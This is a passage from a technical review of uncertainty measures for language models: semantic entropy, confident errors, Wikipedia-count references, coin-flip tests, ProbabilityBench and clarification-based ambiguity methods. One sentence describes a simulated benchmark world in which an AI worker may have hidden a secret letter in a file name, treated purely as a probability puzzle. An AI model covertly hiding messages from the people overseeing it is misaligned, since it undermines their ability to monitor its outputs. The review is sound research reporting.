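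This is the discrete version. In the standard version, the groups' length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than 1, so the 2024 paper rescales them before taking the entropy. The 2023 formula instead took a plain average of the negative log probability over groups, so a rare group counted as much as a common one. For the shares above, it gives 1.93 bits instead of 1.30. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses the older formula, so two papers that report "semantic entropy" may have calculated different quantities.

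With a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the main answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the signal there came from whether the model gave several answers at all. On CoQA, the count alone gave a much lower AUROC of 0.66.

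Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average across 30 combinations of model and dataset, ahead of entropy over strings (0.691), P(True) (0.698) and a classifier trained on the model's internal states (0.687). Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Later benchmarks

Some newer results are close to the original ones. In the baseline setting of *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.807, 0.804 and 0.767 on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But it has not always kept its lead over simpler scores. In *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), semantic entropy averaged only 0.618 across 15 combinations of model and dataset. The probability of the model's top answer averaged 0.715, and the paper's own score, which uses the probabilities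 of the few most likely answers, had the highest average, 0.739.

The sampling method may explain part of that gap. Semantic entropy relies on answers appearing about as often as the model would normally give them. Nguyen and colleagues used diverse beam search, which is designed to find answers that differ from one another, so even a confident model may produce several. They also tuned a cut-off in their score on about 100 questions for each combination, while the other probability scores needed no such tuning.

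Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods and ranked two graph-based scores first. Both compare every pair of sampled answers. One measures the answers' average similarity, and the other estimates how many loose groups they form. The probability of the whole answer ranked next and takes much less computation. But the ranking averages seven metrics, including calibration. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, both graph-based scores had the same AUROC as semantic entropy (0.70) and were far ahead of it only on calibration.

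Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This is consistent with guessing, which would give 0.5, because the margin of error was about 0.04. The margin was that wide because nearly all of the model's answers were wrong, which left few right answers to compare them with.

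Results are similar for commercial models. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per prompt from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and calculated the entropy of the final answers. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. The lowest figure, for GPT-4o, has a wide 95% interval (0.51 to 0.77) because that model made few mistakes. Semantic entropy did no better, but Arana and colleagues grouped answers by exact match after standardizing their format, which makes the two calculations almost identical.

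Those figures also pool three very different tasks. The AUROC was 0.68 on mathematics, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on instructions with a constraint, such as listing three colours in a given format. On the last task, the "answer" was whether the output met the constraint. Any disagreement among the samples therefore meant that at least one had failed, which makes the 0.96 less impressive.

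A long answer can be partly right, so its claims have to be checked separately. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over those answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

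*Kernel Token Contradiction* describes a method that needs less computation and works on tokens. Token entropy can be high because the model is uncertain about a price, as with "699" or "499" after "$1,", or only because several phrasings would fit, as with "an" or "the". The method therefore adjusts token entropy for whether the candidate tokens contradict each other. It is still far from reliable. Even when it flags only the most suspicious claims, enough to catch up to a fifth of the false ones, its average precision is 78%, so roughly one flag in five is a false alarm. A leading alternative has a precision of 69%.

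### What an AUROC leaves out

A score can have a good AUROC and still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Ou and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and the share of answers that are right. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, the gap for semantic entropy was 66 percentage points. Entropy is not a probability, so this figure depends partly on how one converts it into a confidence. Anyone setting a threshold still needs labelled questions to learn the error rate at a given entropy.

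Kuhn and colleagues point out that length normalisation assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Normalisation made a large difference to the results on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where they are short.

The other effect comes from the grader. Several studies count an answer as right if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, is above 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one word in six matches. This gives a score of 0.29 under the version that Nguyen and colleagues use, so the answer counts as wrong. Its length also lowers its total probability, so a score based on total probability would seem to predict an error when it only reflected the answer's length. The rule can also count a wrong answer as right, since "3 October 1998" scores 0.67 against "1 October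 1998".

Many newer studies have a language model do the grading, which avoids these particular mistakes but introduces the grader's own.

### Confident errors

Entropy cannot flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", errors that change with the random seed, rather than misconceptions learned from training data. Their tests counted errors of every kind, so their AUROC probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

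In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They measured how well several scores distinguished each kind of error from right answers, using four models and two datasets.

| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
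| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy's large drop in AUROC follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, no right answer can score lower. AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one. If 80% of right answers also score zero, 80% of these pairs are ties, which count as half. The wrong answer has the lower entropy in the remaining pairs, which count as zero, so the AUROC is 0.40. The other two scores also got much worse, and this is more informative because neither depends on agreement between samples.

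On a set of science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters in one family and from 1 to 70 billion in another. Self-consistent errors, which entropy misses, stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If many of those errors were right answers marked wrong because of a faulty reference, other capable models should give the same answers, so the low overlap is evidence against that explanation. It also means that comparing answers with a second model can reveal many errors that resampling the first one cannot.

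Models can also make confident errors on questions they reliably answer correctly in another context, so learned misconceptions don't explain every confident error. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then changed the context slightly, for example by starting the prompt with a child asking for help with a school project. Models then got some of the questions wrong, and in 10% to 40% of those errors, the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The pattern held whether certainty was measured by semantic entropy or by token probabilities.

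These percentages apply only to questions whose answers the model knew, under prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so they are not error rates for ordinary use. They are still evidence against treating low entropy as a sign that a model is using what it knows. Many of the same questions caused confident errors in two different contexts, so these errors were not random noise. They were also more extreme after post-training. In one setting, the first-token probability was at least 0.5 for about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors and at least 0.9 for about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors.

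*HACK* (2025) found even more errors made with certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. This is expected, because a lower temperature makes samples more alike.

### The clustering critique

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that confident errors reveal a mistake in the whole approach. Semantic entropy sorts a model's answers into groups and measures how concentrated they are. Graph-based scores do much the same without firm boundaries between groups. Like any clustering of unlabelled data, these methods can show how consistent the answers are with each other but not whether they are true. In Chen and colleagues' slides, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times, and the user trusts it because it is consistent.

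The paper extends the argument to P(True) on the grounds that a model's internal states form separate clusters for answers it rates as likely and unlikely to be true. This is a looser use of "cluster", and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is different. They exclude token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models and classifiers trained on correctness labels from the argument.

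They also object that the scores depend on arbitrary settings and are inconsistent with one another. They compared the 10% of questions in a science set that each method ranked as most uncertain. Their figures imply that semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of these questions, when chance alone would give 10%. Semantic entropy and a graph-based score shared about 24%. The set of "uncertain" questions therefore depends heavily on the method, though every method could still predict errors, since each could be detecting different ones.

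One defence is that uncertainty scores should measure how confident a model is in its answer, whether or not the answer is true. If a model is highly confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an accurate score will be low, and the error is the model's. Chen and colleagues accept that such a measure is useful for research, but reply that researchers already judge uncertainty scores by whether they predict correct answers. That is true of all the tests in this section.

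The more practical defence is that consistency predicts correctness. A model tends to repeat the right answer when it knows a fact and to vary its guesses when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues respond that a high AUROC comes mostly from easy cases and hides the dangerous ones. They want evaluators to report how many errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Most current tests are too small for that, because with 300 right answers a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.33%.

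The claim that current methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality" goes too far, because a score unrelated to the facts would not reach an AUROC of 0.79. But an entropy threshold cannot filter out wrong answers that have zero entropy. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with zero entropy on 600 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Accepting only the zero-entropy answers reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 7.7%. No stricter threshold can reduce it further, because those 50 errors already have the lowest possible score.

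## Tests where the true distribution of answers is known

A model asked to name one component of the fire triangle may answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" about equally often. A model trained on nothing about the fire triangle could have the same entropy from guessing among "smoke", "wood" and "matches". Marking the answers right or wrong would distinguish the two models, but checking whether the first model splits its answers in the right proportions requires the true distribution of answers, $p^*$.

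One way to estimate the true distribution $p^*$ is to ask many people the same question. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that such estimates rest on a limited number of labels and can depend on the annotation procedure. Counting how often a body of text states each answer is feasible for thousands of questions, but it assumes that a model should give answers in proportion to those counts. Coins and dice have undisputed probabilities, though few real tasks resemble them. Researchers can also simulate cases with exact probabilities by writing the rule that produces the outcomes, but the rule is invented. Nobody can list all the possible answers to a request like "write a poem", so we can know at most that one request allows more answers than another.

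### Counting facts in Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer by counting passages in English Wikipedia. They took questions from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and had a language model reword each one to ask for a single answer. They then searched 65 million passages for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers. A second language model checked every match, because a passage can contain both without stating the fact. For example, a passage describing Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive doesn't state that he founded the company. Each answer's probability was its share of the confirmed passages.

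For the question about a princess in *Frozen*, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, giving 67% and 33%. The fire triangle counts were nearly even, at 32 for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen. Tomov and colleagues dropped questions in which any valid answer had a count of zero. This left 468 questions from MAQA, with an average reference entropy of 1.60 bits, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, with an average of 0.92 bits.

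The estimate of a model's own distribution comes from 30 answers per question, grouped by meaning. A valid answer that the model never gave counts as having a probability of 1%, which keeps the KL divergence finite. On the fire triangle question, a model that splits its answers evenly has a KL divergence of only 0.01 bits. A model that says "oxygen" every time has an entropy of zero, so entropy wrongly ranks it as less uncertain than the first model, even though its KL divergence is about 3.2 bits.

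Tomov and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned one. They measured concordance, the chance that the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty also has the higher score. TriviaQA, with one right answer per question, served as the comparison. These are the results for semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
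|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Other methods did little better on the ambiguous questions. Disagreement among the three models had a concordance of at least 0.85 on TriviaQA, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA and 0.58 to 0.60 on AmbigQA. Small networks trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from a model's internal states reached at most 0.64 on either ambiguous dataset.

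Tomov and colleagues describe this as close to random, which is accurate for MAQA but slightly understates the results on AmbigQA. When they used semantic entropy from the base Gemma model to predict only whether a question's epistemic uncertainty was above a threshold, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.78 on AmbigQA, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 on MAQA. They attribute the higher figures to the many AmbigQA questions on which one answer has nearly all the counts. Entropy seems to become gradually less useful as ambiguity increases.

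At the highest levels of ambiguity, the relation reversed, and several scores, including semantic entropy, were negatively correlated with epistemic uncertainty. The model tended to be closer to the reference on questions with higher entropy. This fits the earlier 50/50 example, in which low entropy indicated error. A concordance near 0.5 on a mixed set of questions can therefore result from two opposite relations cancelling out.

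The problem was worse for larger models on MAQA. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), semantic entropy's concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, hardly changed on AmbigQA, and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the valid answers and guess widely, so their high entropy does come from ignorance, while larger models know more of the answers, so more of their remaining spread comes from the question having several valid answers.

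### Are the counts the right target?

The model that always answers "oxygen" is also the best argument against this benchmark. It correctly names one component every time, as the question asks, and it may also know the other two. Describing its KL divergence as ignorance is odd, as it is for the model that always answers "metformin".

Tomov and colleagues defend the counts on the grounds that training rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text, so an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce that distribution. They also found that models do better on facts that appear more often, and they cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models' probabilities on factual questions correlated with such counts. But they concede that nobody has shown that language models approach the count distribution as data grow. The argument also has a gap, because the relevant frequency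 would be how often people answer "Elsa" when asked for a princess in *Frozen*, which need not equal the share of passages that mention that she is one.

The robustness checks mostly test whether the counts are accurate. Replacing Wikipedia with RedPajama or the Pile, two large collections of training text, gave similar reference distributions. Across the three sources, semantic entropy's concordance for the base Gemma model ranged from 0.53 to 0.55 on MAQA and from 0.60 to 0.66 on AmbigQA. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on Wikipedia, but all three references are counts, so comparing them cannot show whether counts match the true distribution.

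In another check, Tomov and colleagues treated the counts as noisy evidence about the true proportions. With the most noise allowed, concordance fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA. They read the drop as support for their conclusion, but noise in a reference moves any concordance score towards 0.5. The TriviaQA reference has no such noise, so some of the gap between the datasets could be measurement error. Random error alone would be unlikely to produce the reversal at high ambiguity.

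The estimate of the model's distribution may add another error. The paper's formula weights each sampled answer by its probability, although likely answers already appear more often in the sample. Unless the researchers removed repeats first, this weighting would turn a 60/40 split into about 69/31.

*Why Don't You Know?* tests 16 methods of scoring uncertainty without using reference probabilities. It compares results on 539 questions that have one right answer with results on a matching version of each that has several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The grader accepted any valid answer. Each method was rated by how much the remaining answers improve as the ones it scores as most uncertain are discarded, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is the best possible. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy's rating was 0.589 on the single-answer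 questions and 0.429 on the others. Average token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405, and stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262. On two of the models, however, a few methods did slightly better on the questions with several valid answers.

Semantic entropy still kept almost three quarters of its score here, far more than in the MAQA results. The two tests define error differently. Entropy is still somewhat useful for catching unacceptable answers when several answers are valid, but it is of little use for checking whether the model's proportions are right, at least on questions as ambiguous as MAQA's.

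### Coins, dice and cards

In games of chance, the true distribution of answers is known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten requests, such as flipping a coin or picking a card, and told them to respond only with the result. They sampled each request five times without a cue and five times with an added cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Both models always gave a possible outcome, but their probabilities did not match the true distribution. Both answered "heads" on all ten coin flips and "4" on all ten rolls of a die.

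| Request, with the added cue | Correct entropy (bits) | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 2.58 | 0.45 | 1.16 |

On the coin flip, GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999. Even if "tails" had the remaining 0.001, the KL divergence from a fair coin would be about 4 bits, and the entropy would be almost zero.

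The other seven requests, which each have at least 38 equally likely outcomes, are harder to interpret. The companies' interfaces show only the 20 most likely tokens, and Toney-Wails and Wails combined all other tokens into one category. The entropy of 21 categories at a single token is at most 4.39 bits, but the correct values for these requests range from 5.25 to 8.51 bits, so even a perfect model could look too certain if its whole answer depended on one token. The probability of the most likely answer is more informative. DeepSeek gave its usual card, the seven of hearts, a probability of 0.994, when the correct value is 0.019.

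Asking for randomness sometimes spread the probability over more answers. Asking GPT-4.1 to pick a Shakespeare play "uniformly at random" lowered its probability for the chosen play from 0.66 to 0.20, but the same wording raised DeepSeek's probability for its chosen card from 0.6 to 0.994. Both models could describe the correct distributions when the researchers discussed the tasks with them, so the low entropy on a coin flip does not come from an error about the odds.

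A model's entropy can also be too high. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.005. The model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. If "tails" had the rest, the model's entropy was 0.91 bits when it should have been 0.05. For most types of distribution tested, the model could state the type and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time, but its samples were far from the stated distribution. Larger untrained models did no better. According to *The Randomness Floor* (2026), an earlier test of 11 models on 15 distributions also found consistent failures.

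Arabi and colleagues traced the problem to the token probabilities rather than the sampling step. Changes to prompts and sampling settings removed at most 19% of the error. They then trained the model by rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalizing those it produced too often. This lowered the probability of heads to 0.041, which is much closer to the true value but still eight times too high. A model's entropy on a chance event therefore depends heavily on how it learned to answer, even when it can state the right odds.

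A correct probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, as the two Beta beliefs showed. Predictions based on less evidence change more when new evidence arrives. An ideal observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias would predict a 50% chance of heads after seeing either one head in two flips or twenty in forty. Three more heads would raise the first prediction to 71% and the second to only 53%.

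In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters held their predictions. They showed each model either a full record of flips or a summary of the counts, added new flips, and calculated how many new flips the old belief was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 flips are worth 64 in either form. For the models, a record of 64 was worth 20 to 53, and a summary was worth 9 to 151. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, both forms were worth 58 to 67. Two prompts with the same evidence can lead a model to the same prediction with the same entropy, but the model may revise that prediction much faster after one prompt than after the other.

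### Simulated cases with exact probabilities

The odds of a coin flip are common knowledge, but Dai and colleagues built cases in which a model has to work out the odds from a written description. One case simulates whether a journal or conference will accept a paper. Eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity, each add points according to fixed weights, and a random adjustment then changes the total. The paper is accepted if the adjusted total is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious flaw. The model reads a short memo that leaves out the adjustment and, in the harder settings, one or two of the qualities.

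The exact probability of acceptance is an average over the possible values of whatever the memo omits, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose a theoretical paper has no serious flaw and scores 10 points on everything the memo mentions, but the memo omits novelty. Novelty adds 0, 1.7 or 3.4 points, with probabilities of 48%, 27% and 25%. After the random adjustment, the paper has a 5%, 86% or 95% chance, respectively, of reaching the 11.5 points needed for acceptance. The overall probability of acceptance is 0.48 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.95, or 49%. A model that assigns acceptance a 49% probability is therefore correct, and what the memo leaves out fully justifies its uncertainty.

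Another world concerns companies that may default on their debts, and a third concerns an AI worker that may have hidden a secret letter in a file name. In the third, half the workers hide the letter. If the memo narrows the letter to one of eight and the character in the relevant position is among them, the probability that the worker hid the letter is 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 76.5%. This is because a hidden letter would always match one of the eight, while a random character would match 8 times in 26.

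ProbabilityBench scores the probabilities that models report, not the entropy of their tokens. Eight of its 16 models are "decision models", which return a probability for a yes/no question directly, and the other eight are generative models that write the probability as a number. Dai and colleagues gave each model 25 example memos with their outcomes and calculated the KL divergence of its reported probabilities from the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate in the other two.

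More examples did not always help. On peer review, the average KL divergence of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose from 0.199 nats with no examples to 0.411 with 50. That is worse than always reporting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would give about 0.36 nats. These results suggest that a model's written probability can be a poor estimate of the real one even when everything needed to check it is known. Dai and colleagues did not measure token entropy, so we don't know whether it would do better on the same memos.

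### Requests with many good answers

A model should have high entropy on a request like "Write an email", and always writing the same email would be a fault. Nobody can assign a probability to every possible email, but "Write an email to Dan" clearly allows fewer emails than "Write an email". Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons in *Generation space size* to make 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt allows more answers than the other. Some pairs were factual ("Name a land animal" against "What is the fastest land animal?"), and others asked for a choice from a longer or shorter list.

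The test used ten samples per prompt from each of five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It checked how often each measure was higher for whichever of two prompts had more possible answers. Guessing would give 0.5. Length-normalised entropy scored between 0.42 and 0.61, depending on the model, and semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.58. Two variants of EigenScore did better, at 0.59 to 0.75. EigenScore turns each sample into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how widely the vectors are scattered.

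Semantic entropy probably did poorly in part because it was near its maximum for both prompts. Ten poems about the moon will usually have ten different meanings, and so will ten texts of any kind, so both prompts score close to 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten equally weighted groups. Scatter can still differ between the prompts, because ten poems about the moon have more in common than ten unrelated texts.

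The problem may lie partly with the models. Yu and colleagues assume that a model's range of answers roughly follows the range it should have, but the coin-flip results are a reason to doubt this. If a model always picks the same colour, whether from a list of two or a list of six, even a perfect measure of its spread would not distinguish the two lists. On seven of the eight scores, the smallest Qwen3 model did better than the largest one tested, so greater capability did not ensure a better-matched range. The benchmark also does not measure whether answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a factual question every time still has the right range, because such a question should get only one answer.

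## Tests that vary how ambiguous the input is

A request to name one component of the fire triangle has three right answers, however it is worded. The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has more than one right answer only because it doesn't specify the film. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

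Extra information does not always settle a matter like this. Riedler and colleagues' raters disagreed at least as much after seeing the photographs. When extra information does settle the matter, researchers can add or remove it and measure how a model's entropy changes.

### The clarification method

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the input. It has four steps:

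1. A language model, the clarifier, writes several versions of the question, each of which settles on one reading.
2. The model under test answers each version several times. Grouping the answers by meaning and counting them gives one distribution per version.
3. Averaging these distributions gives an overall distribution, and its entropy is the total uncertainty.
4. The average entropy of the separate distributions is the spread within versions, which Hou and colleagues attribute to the model. The rest of the total is the spread between versions, which they attribute to the input.

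This is the same Bayesian split as in the World Series example, with the meaning of the question as the unknown. Suppose a model reliably names the snake's voice actor in the 2016 film, but for the 1967 film it sometimes names Phil Harris, who voiced the bear.

| Version of the question | Holloway | Harris | Johansson | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 film | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.72 |
| 2016 film | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
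| Average of the two | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.36 |

The average entropy within versions is 0.36 bits, so the method attributes 0.36 bits to the model and the remaining 1 bit to the question. If the model had given Holloway and Johansson equal probability whichever film the question named, the total would have been 1 bit, all of it within versions.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged distribution, not of the model's answers to the original question. If a model always answers "Scarlett Johansson" to the original question, those answers have zero entropy, but the method can still give one bit of ambiguity.

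The attribution is only approximate because the spread within versions includes randomness from sampling, which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats as a separate component. The spread between versions also depends on how often the clarifier writes each reading, which may differ from how often people mean it. If nine in ten people who ask about the snake mean the 2016 film, the ambiguity is 0.47 bits, not the 1 bit that equally common readings would give.

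Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, with ten answers per version. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators marked which real search questions were ambiguous and wrote a clarified version for each reading. They also made a dataset called AmbigInst, whose ambiguities are more obvious, such as an instruction to put objects "in ascending order" without saying of what. These are the AUROCs for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones:

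| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy on the original input | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Spread between generated clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Spread between the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The total uncertainty also predicted wrong answers at least as well as semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.723 against 0.638 on search questions and 0.897 against 0.882 on school mathematics. Those tests, however, used paraphrases of the questions rather than clarifications.

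### Do the clarifications cover what people mean?

If the clarifier writes two versions of the question and both are about the 1967 film, the spread between versions is zero and the question looks clear. A clarification that asks about something else can make the question look more ambiguous than it is. For example, "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has a definite answer, but that answer is not valid for the original question, which is about the snake. Tang and colleagues therefore require each clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. They count clarifications with the same answer as one reading.

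The gap between 0.717 and 0.898 on AmbigQA suggests that generated clarifications miss many readings. Hou and colleagues say that the dataset's ambiguities are often subtle, citing its creators' remark that many become apparent only after reading Wikipedia pages. But the gap may overstate the problem, because AmbigQA has separate clarified versions only for questions that its annotators marked as ambiguous. Using those versions may therefore partly reveal which questions are labeled ambiguous.

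Hou and colleagues also ran the method a second time on the clarified questions and found much less spread between versions. This is weak evidence that the clarifications covered the possible readings, because the same clarifier wrote both rounds and would probably miss the same readings twice. In a more direct test, they treated one annotated answer as the one the user wanted and checked whether the model gave it for any clarified version. Adding clarifications made this more likely, but the improvement was smaller on AmbigQA than on AmbigInst.

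The AmbigQA result has not replicated well. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reran the method and got an AUROC of 0.607 with GPT-4 and between 0.617 and 0.646 with three newer models. One difference is that Hou and colleagues had shown their GPT-4 clarifier the 16 most similar training questions for each input question, while Lee and colleagues used the same three examples throughout. Some of the original success may have come from teaching the clarifier what this dataset's annotators consider ambiguous.

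A clarifier also cannot write down a reading it hasn't learned. Tang and colleagues estimated how many of AmbigQA's valid answers various models could produce. Larger, more capable models generally did better, but even the strongest fell well short of the average number the dataset lists.

Even the dataset's lists record every reading the annotators could find, rather than what askers had in mind. Someone who asks about the snake after watching the 2016 film, for example, has only one reading in mind. The tests so far measure how well clarifications cover the annotators' readings, so how well they match what askers meant is still largely unknown.

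### Tracing uncertainty to parts of the input

A user can't tell from a single ambiguity score what to clarify. Lee and colleagues' method, ShaQ, has a language model mark the ambiguous phrases and write possible meanings for each. The model under test then answers the question under every combination of meanings, and ShaQ attributes a share of the variation between combinations to each phrase.

In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. He could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. If all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, the entropy is 0.81 bits. Clarifying only the man lowers it by an average of 0.31 bits, to 0.5. If the bank has already been clarified, an average of 0.5 bits remains, and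 clarifying the man removes it.

ShaQ gives each span its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the span's contribution over every possible order of clarifying the spans. For the man, this is the average of 0.31 and 0.5, or 0.41 bits. The bank gets the same, and the two add up to the full 0.81. Counting only what each span contributes when the other is already clear would give 0.5 bits each, for a total of 1 bit, which exceeds the full 0.81.

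Weighting every combination equally is a weakness. Lee and colleagues note that if the man is a bank robber, the bank is unlikely to be a riverbank, but their calculation gives that combination the same weight as the others.

They tested ShaQ on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as the dog item. In AmbiEnt, linguists marked the pairs for which different readings lead to different labels. The AUROCs for detecting ambiguity were:

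| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Hou and colleagues' method | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 0.572 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.777 |

ShaQ's advantage over the older method is small on AmbigQA, and it disappeared with GPT-5.4-mini (0.646 for the older method and 0.636 for ShaQ). The advantage is large on AmbiEnt, but some of it could come from the step that marks spans, since marking them already involves judging whether the input is ambiguous. ShaQ still had an AUROC of 0.80 among the items in which it had marked at least two spans, so the entropy calculation seems to contribute too.

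Lee and colleagues also had a language model play a user who rewrites an ambiguous question after seeing the uncertainty scores. The model made shorter edits when it was shown which spans were uncertain than when it was shown the semantic entropy (5.5 words against 6.5), and entropy fell slightly more (0.039 against 0.033). A fall in entropy doesn't mean the rewrite was right, because settling on a reading the user didn't intend would also lower it.

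### Questions matched in everything but the source of uncertainty

AmbigQA's ambiguous questions differ from its clear ones in topic and wording, so comparisons between them can reflect those differences as well as ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* avoids most of this problem by adding a vague third version to its matched pairs of single-answer and multi-answer questions. GPT-5 made it by removing a detail from the single-answer question. For example, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup might become one about "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 often did this poorly, so human annotators had to edit 218 of its 592 vague questions and reject 26. The models' answers were similar in length across the three question types.

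To test the effect of ambiguity, the researchers pooled the clear single-answer questions with the vague ones. They counted a response to a vague question as right only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The ratings below use the same scale as those for the multi-answer questions, where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. In each cell, the left number is for the clear questions alone and the right number is for the pooled set.

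| Model | Semantic entropy | Average token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.59 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 → 0.39 | 0.57 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.56 |

Both kinds of entropy became less useful, while stated confidence held up better and was the best method on Qwen's pooled set. Entropy was still somewhat useful, though. The models almost never asked for clarification, so nearly all the vague questions counted as errors. If entropy had been no higher on those than on the clear questions the models got right, its ratings would have fallen much further. A phrase like "those tournaments" with nothing to refer to is an obvious kind of ambiguity, and it seems to raise entropy more than the subtler kind in AmbigQA does.

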